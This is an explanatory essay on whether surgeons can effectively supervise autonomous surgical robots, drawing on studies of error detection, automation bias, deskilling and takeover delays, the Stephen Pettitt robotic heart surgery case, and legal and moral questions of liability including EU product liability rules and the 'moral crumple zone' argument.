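| Injury | Named the organ, plain video | Named it as it happened, plain video | Named the organ, coloured video | Named it as it happened, coloured video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ureter, routine operation | 22.7% | 5.3% | 40.0% | 20.0% |
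| Ureter, difficult operation | 28.0% | 4.0% | 50.7% | 18.7% |
| Pancreas | 70.7% | 32.0% | 77.3% | 32.0% |

On the plain video, only four of 75 surgeons caught the injury to one ureter as it happened, meaning during the 10 to 18 seconds of movements that caused it, and three of 75 caught the injury to the other. If supervisors did no better with a robot, a perfect stop button would prevent about one such injury in 20.

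These figures may underestimate supervisors. The operating teams had missed two of the three injuries during surgery, so the clips were probably harder than average. Ryu and colleagues also told the surgeons to click once an injury had occurred, not when they saw one coming, whereas a good supervisor would stop the robot early. In other ways the test was easy, because the surgeons knew what to look for, had to concentrate for only a few minutes, and had nothing else to do. Each injury also comes from a single patient, so another set of clips could give quite different percentages.

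A better-qualified supervisor would probably help more with some injuries than others. On the plain video, surgeons with a Japanese certificate of advanced skill in keyhole surgery named the pancreatic injury more often than those without it (85% against 63%). But only four of the 26 certified surgeons (15%) named the ureter injury in the routine operation, compared with 13 of the other 49 (27%). The groups are too small to show that skill was a disadvantage there, but it clearly wasn't enough for surgeons to identify the injury reliably.

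The surgeons also reported injuries that hadn't happened. Among those who saw the plain video, 9% reported an injury in one uninjured patient and 20% in the other. A surgeon supervising a robot would intervene needlessly after some of these false alarms, which can also injure patients.

Real supervision would last much longer than a three-minute clip. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people spend two hours watching a pointer that moved around a dial in regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. Within the first half hour, they were missing noticeably more of the jumps. A surgeon's attention may last longer because an operation is far more interesting than the dial, but a reliable robot gives her less to respond to than operating by hand does.

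People are also more likely to miss errors when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If a robot needs stopping in one out of 50 hour-long operations, the surgeon would watch for about 50 hours between errors, and would have good reason to expect no error in the next hour.

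### Agreeing with a wrong suggestion

Some robots would wait for approval before acting. This would give the surgeon time to look, but she would see the robot's answer before forming her own, which can lead to automation bias.

In *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), Morais and colleagues tested whether surgeons could catch an AI's mistakes, using 19 surgeons and 20 still frames from gallbladder operations overlaid with mock AI suggestions. The surgeons accepted 76.9% of the correct suggestions and 60.6% of the wrong ones (43 of 71). They could tell the two apart to some extent, but a 16-percentage-point gap is small when a wrong suggestion could lead to a cut in the wrong place.

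Suppose a robot makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 10 are wrong, and surgeons respond at the same rates. They would refuse 39.4% of the wrong suggestions, stopping about four errors, and 23.1% of the 990 correct ones, or about 229. They would therefore turn down nearly 60 good suggestions for every error they stopped. This may be worthwhile to prevent four injuries if a refusal only means another look at the tissue. But if the surgeon takes over by hand each time, 229 needless takeovers could cause more harm than the four errors would have.

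Those numbers illustrate the problem but don't predict what would happen in an operating theatre. Surgeons usually settle a doubt about anatomy by pulling on the tissue, moving the camera or seeing where a tube leads, and they can't do any of this with a still frame. They would probably judge better in a real operation if they took the time to do these things, but blood, smoke and time pressure could make it harder.

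The error rate also matters, because people who see a wrong suggestion every few minutes have good reason to stay suspicious. Nearly a fifth of the suggestions in the experiment were wrong, assuming each surgeon judged each frame once, compared with 1% in the calculation. With a machine that is right 99% of the time, surgeons would probably refuse fewer correct suggestions, but they might also stop fewer than four of the 10 errors.

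Radiologists show the same weakness. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing what they believed was an AI's rating. When the suggested rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues planted the errors in 12 of 40 test cases, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in a real clinic could be quite different.

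A machine can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, 10 British screening readers looked at 60 mammogram examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and deliberately included many errors. The result is still worrying for a robot that is supposed to call the surgeon back when it finds unexpected bleeding, because she may be less likely to notice the bleeding herself if the robot doesn't call.

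Telling supervisors about automation bias may not protect them from it. Sánchez reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training. Those given advice containing deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those given sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the problem without removing it. The EU's AI Act requires makers to help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, but these doctors were presumably already aware of it.

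Surgeons can also judge AI too favourably when they have plenty of time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a test in which cardiac surgeons rated how five AI language models had handled 15 complex cases. After seeing answers written by experts, the surgeons changed 7.6% of their ratings from favourable to unfavourable and only 2.6% the other way. Most ratings didn't change, so the surgeons' tendency to accept plausible but wrong reasoning was fairly mild.

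In another experiment reviewed by Sánchez, doctors did about as badly when they thought the wrong advice came from a human expert, so part of the difficulty isn't specific to machines. Some surgeons would also struggle to check a robot's reading of the anatomy because they aren't sure of the anatomy themselves. In a pilot study, *An artificial intelligence-based navigation system for enhancing anatomical recognition and safety*, trainee surgeons working without AI identified the surface of the gallbladder with only 62% accuracy, although they had typically taken part in more than 60 gallbladder removals. Senior surgeons would presumably do better, but less experienced surgeons often do this operation in emergencies, according to the same paper.

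### How far the tool travels

Suppose the surgeon has noticed the error, understood it and decided to stop the robot. The tool keeps moving until the command takes effect. The distance it covers is its speed multiplied by the delay:

distance = speed × delay

If the tool moves at 5 millimetres a second and takes 1.5 seconds to stop after the surgeon first becomes alarmed, it travels 7.5 millimetres in that time. The common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, is usually no more than about 6 millimetres wide in a healthy adult, and the cystic duct is usually narrower. A tool heading for the common bile duct could therefore go through it before stopping.

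| Tool speed | Delay of 0.5 s | Delay of 1.5 s | Delay of 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mm/s | 0.5 mm | 1.5 mm | 3 mm |
| 5 mm/s | 2.5 mm | 7.5 mm | 15 mm |
| 10 mm/s | 5 mm | 15 mm | 30 mm |

A delay of 1.5 seconds isn't pessimistic. People can press a button about a quarter of a second after a light they are waiting for comes on, but a surgeon gets no such signal and has to notice that one movement is wrong after thousands that were right. Ryu and colleagues' figures suggest that surgeons often take longer to notice than the 10 or 18 seconds in which the injury happens, or never notice at all.

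To keep the distance under 2 millimetres at 5 millimetres a second, the whole delay would have to be under 0.4 seconds, which seems too short for a person to make a judgement. Slowing the robot to 1 millimetre a second near a duct would allow two seconds. For this step, the robot's speed may matter more than the surgeon's alertness.

The formula covers only movement through space. When scissors are already around a duct, the blades may need only a fraction of a second to close, and a hot instrument can burn tissue without moving. One of the ureteral injuries in the videos was a burn. In these cases, the surgeon has to stop the robot before the dangerous action begins, so she needs to know what it is about to do.

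### Taking over after watching

Pressing stop is much quicker than resuming the task. Most research on takeovers comes from driving, where a person can go from passenger to driver within seconds. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The participants took about 2 to 26 seconds. Nobody had told them to hurry, so they would probably have been faster in an emergency, though perhaps also clumsier.

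A supervisor can be watching the task and still fail to step in. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had people supervise a very reliable automated car on a test track for about half an hour. Then a stationary object appeared in the lane, and the car didn't react to it. Of 76 drivers, 21 crashed into the object, even though they were looking at it and had been told about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. These drivers seem to have seen the object clearly, but they expected the car to deal with it.

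A surgeon has years of training and a stronger sense of what could go wrong, so she may well do better than an ordinary driver. But her task after the takeover is much harder. A driver usually has to brake or steer, which most adults can do without thinking. A surgeon who takes over halfway through a gallbladder removal has to work out which clips are in place, where the blood is coming from and what the robot has already cut, and she may not have held the instruments all morning.

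Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, explained why automation tends to leave people with the hardest part of the job. Her argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) applies almost unchanged to a surgical robot:

1. Engineers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate.
2. People are left with the parts that were too difficult, and with watching the machine in case it fails.
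3. Even well-motivated people are poor at watching for rare events over long periods.
4. Taking over requires practised skills and an up-to-date understanding of what is going on, and people lose both when a machine does the routine work.

The operator therefore has to do the hardest work with the least practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

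As a made-up example, suppose a surgeon used to remove 100 gallbladders a year by hand. A robot now does the operations, and she has to take over in one out of 50. She finishes only two a year by hand, both of which the robot couldn't complete, and she no longer does the straightforward ones that kept her in practice. One of the patients in Nashville asked whether the surgeon would still know how to finish, and this example shows why a surgeon might not.

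Bainbridge's argument is compatible with automation improving safety overall. *The digital scalpel*, an article on the future of surgery, points out that autopilots made flying much safer even though they also made pilots complacent and weakened their manual skills. A robot that rarely made mistakes could likewise reduce injuries even if its supervisor became worse at catching the mistakes it did make. But the safety would then come from the robot, and telling patients that they were safe because a surgeon was watching would be misleading.

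### Whether skills fade

The best evidence on deskilling in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a flexible camera. AI software can draw a box around anything suspicious. One measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had started to use such software. They looked only at examinations done without it, in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors may have come to rely on the boxes. However,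 the patients may also have differed between the two periods, and the study couldn't rule that out because examinations weren't randomly assigned.

A Norwegian trial found no such decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

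| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers removed it, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level when the analysis adjusted for differences between patients.

The two studies may not conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their performance without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once people go back to working unaided. That would reassure a hospital that withdrew its robots, but a supervising surgeon is in the Polish doctors' position, because she has to take over while the robot is still doing most of her work.

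In the Norwegian trial, experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times their odds before it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The corresponding estimate in Poland was 0.69, but that study counted adenomas rather than polyps. The Norwegian data therefore make a lasting fall as large as Poland's unlikely, though a smaller one is possible. The results for the inexperienced doctors are less informative because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

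In both studies, the doctors still steered the camera and removed polyps themselves, and the software only helped them look. A surgeon who watches a robot sew also stops sewing herself. She would probably lose more skill than those doctors did, but nobody has measured this. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* proposes testing whether trainees still perform well without the guidance they trained with. Hospitals could test supervising surgeons the same way.

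### The experts who left the operating theatre

Supervision can also fail when the robot does nothing by itself. In early 2015, Stephen Pettitt, 69, became the first person in the United Kingdom to have a leaking heart valve repaired with a robot, a da Vinci at the Freeman Hospital in Newcastle. The surgeon commanded every movement, so the robot's autonomy level was 0. Pettitt died days later of multiple organ failure.

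The lead surgeon was new to the procedure. He had watched similar operations abroad and practised alone on a simulator, but had no face-to-face training with the robot, according to the Oxford Times. The hospital was relying on proctors, experts who attend a surgeon's early operations with a new technique. A proctor is there to observe and intervene if something seems to be going wrong, according to *Robotic surgery and the coroner*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper. The clinical director told the inquest that he had agreed to the operation "slightly hesitantly", knowing proctors would be present, according to the BBC's *Robot surgery experts 'left theatre before end of heart operation'*.

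The proctors left partway through the operation. The hospital's robotics coordinator said no staff knew they were going. On the last day of the inquest, it emerged that they couldn't have taken over anyway, because they had flown in from abroad and were not registered with the General Medical Council, which licenses doctors in the United Kingdom.

The main problem was responding to the trouble, not noticing it. Stitches were out of line, blood covered the robot's camera, and the coordinator described a tense atmosphere in the room. But the team hadn't agreed when to give up on the robot and open the chest, so nobody had a clear reason to decide. The surgeon eventually switched to open surgery, but Pettitt's heart went without its normal blood supply for more than six hours. A heart specialist told the inquest that surgeons become increasingly nervous after two or three hours.

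Another expert thought Pettitt would have had only a 1% to 2% chance of dying in a conventional operation. The coroner, Karen Dilks, concluded that he died of complications of the operation and "in part, because the operation was undertaken with robotic assistance", according to the BBC's *Newcastle robot surgery inquest*. She also said that the hospital trust should have a policy on the use of proctors. Press reports of her conclusion don't include a finding that he would have lived if the proctors had stayed. The proctors could at least have advised the surgeon to convert to a conventional operation sooner, since giving advice doesn't require a licence to operate.

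The published accounts disagree on some dates. The Oxford Times dates the operation to February 2015 and the BBC to March. Penningtons Manches Cooper dates the coroner's report on preventing future deaths to November 2018, but the official entry, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Stephen Pettitt* (2019), gives 25 January 2019 and shows that the coroner sent it to the Royal College of Surgeons of England. These differences don't affect the main point, which is that the clinical director believed experts would supervise the operation, but those experts had no authority to take over and no agreed duty to stay until the end.

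### Where people do catch errors

Human review works well in some parts of medicine. The strongest example is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, in which nearly 106,000 women had their mammograms read either by radiologists with AI support or by two readers, as is standard. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. This suggests that the radiologists rejected some of the software's false marks, although the software may also have made few.

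In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, AI support raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. The software sometimes draws a box around harmless spots, which doctors have to dismiss throughout the day. Some doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' study found its sound signal disturbing, but a false box requires little more than a second look.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when a person can easily check its output by inspecting the spot it has marked. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the results. A radiologist can re-examine an image for as long as she likes, and nothing happens to the patient in the meantime. A surgeon has the same opportunity just before an irreversible step, such as when the scissors are open around the duct and the robot is waiting, but much less of one while the robot is moving. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic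 Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that recognises the anatomy around the gallbladder, favours uses that don't turn "an imperfect prediction into an irreversible operative action".

Software can also help the supervisor. In Ryu and colleagues' study, software that coloured in the ureter raised the share of surgeons who caught the injury as it happened from about 5% to about 20%, with no clear increase in false alarms. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software, though she took no part in the statistical analysis. A robot's supervisor might gain less. If the robot cuts a ureter because its software hasn't recognised it, the same software won't colour it in for the supervisor either, so the warning would need to come from a separate system.

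Training can also improve people's chances of catching a mistake in time. Bile duct injuries became a serious concern when surgeons first adopted keyhole gallbladder removal. SAGES (2025), an American society of keyhole and endoscopic surgeons, credits years of work on training and technique with bringing the injury rate below that of open surgery. But those surgeons were learning to avoid their own errors, which is easier to practise than catching a machine's rare errors.

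Surgeons also sometimes correct a mistake late. In one of the two ureteral injuries that Ryu and colleagues used, the surgeon noticed the damage later in the operation and rejoined the tube before finishing. In the other, nobody noticed until two days after surgery, and the patient needed another procedure to place a stent. When Yee and colleagues' surgeon had to finish a rabbit operation by hand, a safety limit had already stopped the robot, so the surgeon needed only the last of the five steps.

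## Who is held responsible when the surgeon was only supervising

If surgeons miss many of a robot's errors, some patients will be injured while a surgeon is watching. She will have been in charge, though she did not move the instrument that caused the injury. Whether she should be blamed depends partly on whether she could have prevented it. The public, the law and ethicists don't always treat that question the same way.

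### Whom the public blames

The largest survey on the subject, iRobotSurgeon, ran online throughout 2020. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2022) reports on 2,191 completed questionnaires from 78 countries. Each questionnaire described five operations that harmed a patient and asked who was most responsible: the surgeon, the robot's maker, the hospital or another party. In the table, the surgeon's share in the third scenario and the maker's shares in the first and fourth were calculated by subtracting published figures from the survey's totals.

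| Scenario | Surgeon most responsible | Maker most responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A surgeon operating remotely through a robot cuts a major blood vessel | 68% | 8% |
| 2. A robotic telescope misinforms the surgeon, who cuts a vessel | At most 30% | 70% |
| 3. A robot misplaces a spinal screw while the surgeon supervises | 24% | 63% |
| 4. A robot plans and performs a hip replacement under supervision; it goes to plan, but the pain gets worse | 46% | 14% |
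| 5. A robot makes all the decisions in a cancer operation and can't manage a complication | 33% | 37% |

In the fifth scenario, another 23% chose the hospital, so respondents were split almost evenly. Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame surgeons less as robots make more decisions, but still place some blame on the surgeon even when the robot makes all of them.

The first part of that conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the scenarios differ in what went wrong as well as in the robot's autonomy. The surgeon makes all the decisions in the first two scenarios, yet the surgeon's share of the blame falls by more than half when the cause is faulty equipment. In the fourth, the robot does more than in the third, but the surgeon's share nearly doubles. The robot made no technical error in that operation, and the surgeon had recommended it. More than half of the survey's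 "another party" answers came from this scenario, and the most common comment with such answers was that nobody was responsible. People seem to have assigned blame according to what failed and who had chosen it, and may have paid little attention to the level of autonomy.

The third scenario comes closest to the supervision patients ask for. Only about a quarter of respondents blamed the supervising surgeon, but they had read that an investigation had found the surgeon's programming correct. They weren't told whether the surgeon could have seen the screw going off course. After a real accident, people often have to form an opinion before any investigation has finished.

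Respondents could name only one party, so the survey can't show how they would have divided the blame. Jain and Fosch-Villaronga asked about clinicians and makers separately. In their European sample, 67% wanted to keep today's liability rules, under which health professionals and hospitals are responsible for harm during a procedure, and 89% wanted makers to be responsible for technical faults. If everyone answered both questions, at least 56% must have wanted both. A total of 553 people wanted makers to be responsible to third parties such as patients, as well as to the doctors and hospitals that use the robots. Respondents were not very comfortable with giving robots their own legal identity, which might have relieved everyone else of responsibility.

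Brar and colleagues found a similar view of malfunctions in Britain, where 61.8% of respondents held the maker responsible. They also found that older, less educated and non-medical people were more inclined to hold doctors accountable. In iRobotSurgeon, health care workers and better-educated people blamed surgeons more. These results conflict, but neither is strong evidence. The British sample was small, and in iRobotSurgeon all the personal characteristics together explained under 3% of the variation in blame.

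All three surveys suggest that people hold the maker responsible when the equipment fails. They don't establish what people would think of a supervisor who had a fair chance to notice the failure and didn't.

### What a patient would have to prove against the surgeon

A patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the surgeon owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused an injury. *AI and Liability in Health Care* (2021) analyses American malpractice claims using much the same elements. The duty is rarely in doubt, since a surgeon who agrees to supervise a robot has taken on the patient, but it is harder to show that the surgeon fell below the standard and that this caused the injury.

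A supervising surgeon is judged against a reasonably competent surgeon in the same position. In England, she usually meets that standard if a responsible body of surgeons would have acted as she did, provided that their view is logically defensible. Hardly anyone supervises a robot that cuts soft tissue, so there is no established practice to compare her with. There is little regulation to judge her by either. According to Counsel's *Robotics the future of surgery*, the Royal College of Surgeons accepts that regulation demands little of surgeons who try out new kinds of operation. A court would probably turn to the maker's instructions, the hospital's policy and expert witnesses. A surgeon who was answering emails when the policy required her to watch the screen continuously would have trouble defending herself.

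If the supervising surgeon was watching but didn't see the error, the court would have to decide what a reasonable supervisor would have noticed. In the video experiment by Ryu and colleagues, about 95% of surgeons failed to identify a ureteral injury while it was happening. A surgeon who missed such an injury could argue that nearly all of her colleagues would have missed it. The argument could fail, because a court can find that a profession's usual practice is careless, but it is hard to call someone negligent for failing at something that very few competent people can do.

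Evidence that supervisors are poor at catching errors could also protect supervisors who didn't try. The patient usually has to prove that careful supervision would more likely than not have prevented the injury. Suppose an attentive surgeon would catch a certain kind of error 30% of the time, and the supervising surgeon had her back to the screen when it happened. She was careless, but careful supervision probably wouldn't have prevented the injury. The claim would fail in England, though some American states would award partial damages for the lost chance of avoiding the injury.

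A surgeon may face criminal charges as well as a lawsuit. *Trusting robots*, a chapter on surgeons' legal responsibility, explains that Swiss criminal and civil law both define negligence and the related duties of care. Swiss criminal law also has a "principle of trust", which lets members of a team rely on one another to work properly unless there are signs of trouble. If courts extended it to robots, a surgeon could rely on a well-tested one until something looked wrong. That would be reasonable for a surgeon who uses the robot as a tool, but less so for a supervisor, whose job is to check the robot's work.

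### What the hospital owes

A hospital usually pays for the negligence of the surgeons it employs. It also has its own duties to patients, such as providing trained staff, maintaining the equipment and organising the work safely. These duties matter more in the United States, where many surgeons are not hospital employees.

This system can leave a gap when a robot does the cutting. A hospital pays if a surgeon it employs carelessly cuts the wrong duct. When a robot makes the same cut, no employee has made it carelessly and the robot can't be negligent, so the patient has to find fault with the supervision, the hospital's arrangements or the product.

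Poor supervision arrangements may be easier to prove than a lapse of attention. A rota that gives one surgeon three operating rooms is written evidence of a decision somebody made in advance, while it is much harder to reconstruct what a surgeon was looking at for ten seconds during an operation.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove when AI causes harm, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Each country's own law therefore still governs negligence.

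### Claims against the maker

Under product liability, the patient has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone at the company was careless. The EU has had such rules since 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces them, and several of its provisions matter for supervised robots.

It treats software as a product. A robot is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after sale. A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective, as it does after an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient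 may need to show only that a defect was likely. The maker may try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Another presumption applies when a product fails to meet mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the injury that occurred. If Article 14 of the AI Act comes to cover surgical robots, a patient could argue that a robot was defective because nobody could effectively oversee it.

Under Article 13, the most important provision for supervisors, a maker's liability to the patient isn't reduced because someone else's "act or omission" also contributed to the damage. If a defective robot cuts the wrong tube and the surgeon fails to press stop, the maker still owes the patient full compensation. The maker may be able to recover some of the money from the hospital, depending on national law, but it can't use a contract with the hospital to limit the patient's claim.

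Supervision could still help the maker dispute that the robot was defective. The patient must establish a defect before Article 13 applies, and the maker could argue that there was none because it designed the robot for use with an attentive surgeon and stated this in the manual. The court would have to decide whether people are entitled to expect a robot that is safe even when its supervisor reacts as an ordinary person would. They probably are, since lapses of attention are highly foreseeable. No court appears to have decided this for a surgical robot.

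The maker also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That could matter for robots with learned software, which can fail in ways their builders did not expect. Countries may opt out of this defence, and Finland plans to keep excluding it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. In late summer, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany has since published its act in the official gazette, on 27 October, and the act takes effect on 9 December, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will also be able to order disclosure from third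 parties, which could include a hospital that holds the robot's logs. Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, though its government said it would meet the deadline, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A patient in a country that misses the deadline generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

The new rules cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The old rules still apply to a robot that a hospital bought in 2025, even if it injures somebody in 2030. Britain is further behind, with the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software as a product and expecting to report in late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

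American law gives the maker more room to blame the surgeon. Jamjoom and colleagues mention the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which a company that has adequately warned the doctor about a device's risks may not have to warn the patient. A warning such as "supervise at all times" could therefore help the company in court, even if few surgeons can follow it. The patient may still argue that the design was defective. Warning the surgeon also isn't always enough. In 2017 the Washington Supreme Court held that Intuitive Surgical had a duty to warn the hospital that bought a da Vinci, as well as the doctor who used it. A duty to warn the hospital makes sense for supervision too, since the hospital decides who supervises and how many rooms they cover.

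### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. She is concerned with operators who had only limited control over what the system did.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misled by their instruments shut off emergency pumps and made the accident worse. Nothing showed the level of cooling water directly, and no indicator showed that valves were in the wrong position. Managers had also put up with a recurring blockage for weeks. Newspapers nevertheless reported that human error was mainly to blame.

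Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and two fairly junior pilots who were used to monitoring an automated aircraft had to fly it themselves. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. At one point the aircraft's angle was so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again.

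Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails, the pilot is officially the only part of the system that malfunctioned. The same could happen in surgery. If regulators authorise a robot on the assumption that a surgeon will stop its errors, every error that gets through officially counts as the surgeon's failure.

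Written out for a surgeon, the argument goes like this:

1. It is fair to blame a person for an injury only if she had a real chance to prevent it.
2. Some supervisors have no such chance, because the robot is too fast, the error is too hard to see, or they are responsible for too many patients.
3. People will tend to blame them anyway, because they were nearest and were nominally in charge.

Therefore, some supervisors will take blame that they don't deserve.

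The first premise is broadly right but needs qualifying. A surgeon who can't prevent an injury when it happens may have had a chance earlier, when she agreed to supervise a robot she had never trained on. A drunk driver can't brake in time either, and we blame him for getting into the car. Blame for the injury is also different from blame for carelessness. The surgeon with her back to the screen did something wrong even if watching would have made no difference, but it isn't obvious that she should be blamed for the patient's injury. And "a real chance" comes in degrees. A supervisor who would catch nine errors in ten clearly has one and a supervisor who would catch one in twenty hardly does, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between them.

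The evidence for the third premise is mixed. Jamjoom and colleagues say their results support it, because a third of respondents blamed the surgeon in the scenario where the robot made every decision. But that surgeon had referred the patient for the operation, and respondents blamed the maker slightly more. In the spinal screw case, the supervising surgeon mostly escaped blame. Jamjoom and colleagues also cite research by Awad and colleagues on cars that share control with a driver, which found that people blamed the driver more than the car when both had made an error.

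Elish gives a counterexample from medicine. In the 1980s, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The technicians had no way of knowing, and the blame fell on the software and its maker. By the time the accidents became widely known, investigators had spent months working out the cause. Elish suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when an accident gets immediate publicity and they appear to have been in control. A surgeon standing beside a robot with a stop button would appear to be in control.

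The death of a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 shows how hard real cases are to classify. A self-driving Uber test car failed to identify her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, was looking down and may have been streaming a television programme. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She probably had a real chance to prevent the death, so she isn't a pure case of a moral crumple zone. But Uber had designed a job that people are known to do badly, and had recently cut the crew from two people to one.

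### In defence of a named person

Elish grants that it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since machines can't be accountable in the same way. One can also argue that a named supervisor is worth having even if she is sometimes blamed unfairly, because a surgeon who knows she will have to answer for the result is more likely to read the manual, check the setup and refuse to start when something is wrong. Jain and Fosch-Villaronga think their respondents wanted to keep the current rules partly because they hoped liability would deter surgeons from being careless.

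The patient also needs someone to turn to. An autonomous robot may involve a manufacturer, a software supplier, a maintenance contractor and a hospital committee, and each can blame the others. Elish notes that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this "the problem of many hands". A patient recovering from a bad operation is in no state to work out who is responsible. A surgeon who comes to the bedside and explains what happened helps, even if none of it was her fault.

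This seems right about explanations but less convincing about incentives, which depend on whether the person who fears the blame can change anything. A surgeon who can refuse a third operating room without damaging her career will make the hospital more careful. If she can't refuse, naming her as responsible may make the hospital less careful, because its managers know she will be questioned first.

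Brookings' *When medical robots fail* argues that if software meant to warn doctors about drug interactions gets one wrong, the patient should ideally be able to sue both the doctor and the vendor. The doctor might still bear most of the responsibility, but keeping the vendor liable gives it a reason to improve the product. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale goes further in Citeline's *More Robots In The Operating Room Could Mean More Lawsuits*, suggesting that liability without fault might deter companies from automating fields of medicine too early, while those fields still depend on human expertise. That deterrent is weaker if supervisors take the blame.

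### One bad cut under three arrangements

Suppose a robot removing a gallbladder mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct and cuts it, and the patient needs major surgery to rebuild the duct. The wrong duct was marked on the screen for 20 seconds before the scissors closed. Who is held responsible depends heavily on what the surgeon was supposed to be doing.

In the first version, the surgeon was watching continuously from beside the patient, with a stop button. She had 20 seconds, which was enough time to press it but may not have been enough to realise that the robot had the anatomy wrong despite indicating high confidence. If expert witnesses testified that many good surgeons would have accepted the marking, a negligence claim against her would probably fail, and it would be harsh to blame her. The patient has a better claim against the maker, which would struggle to argue that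 a robot that cuts the wrong duct isn't defective.

In the second version, the robot stopped with the scissors open and waited, and she pressed "approve" after three seconds. Her legal position is now much worse, because she could have taken as long as she liked, moved the camera or pulled on the tissue before approving. Surgeons learn to clear away tissue before cutting until they can see that only two structures enter the gallbladder. If she approved without that view, most surgeons would call it a mistake. Blaming her seems fair, unless she had no real opportunity to use the pause. If the robot had asked for her approval 200 times that morning, or the hospital reprimanded surgeons for delays, the robot's design or the hospital would deserve a good part of the criticism. Under the EU directive, the maker would still owe the patient full compensation for a defect, whatever she approved.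 An American maker would argue that her approval was the real cause of the injury.

In the third version, the surgeon was covering three rooms and was next door, controlling another patient's bleeding. The robot raised no alarm, and she had no chance to prevent the cut. On Elish's reasoning, nobody should blame her for it, though they could ask why she let the robot reach the most dangerous step while she was busy. The hospital looks like the obvious defendant. It ignored the maker's instructions if they required one surgeon for each robot, but if they allowed one surgeon to cover three rooms, the maker can hardly complain that she was absent.

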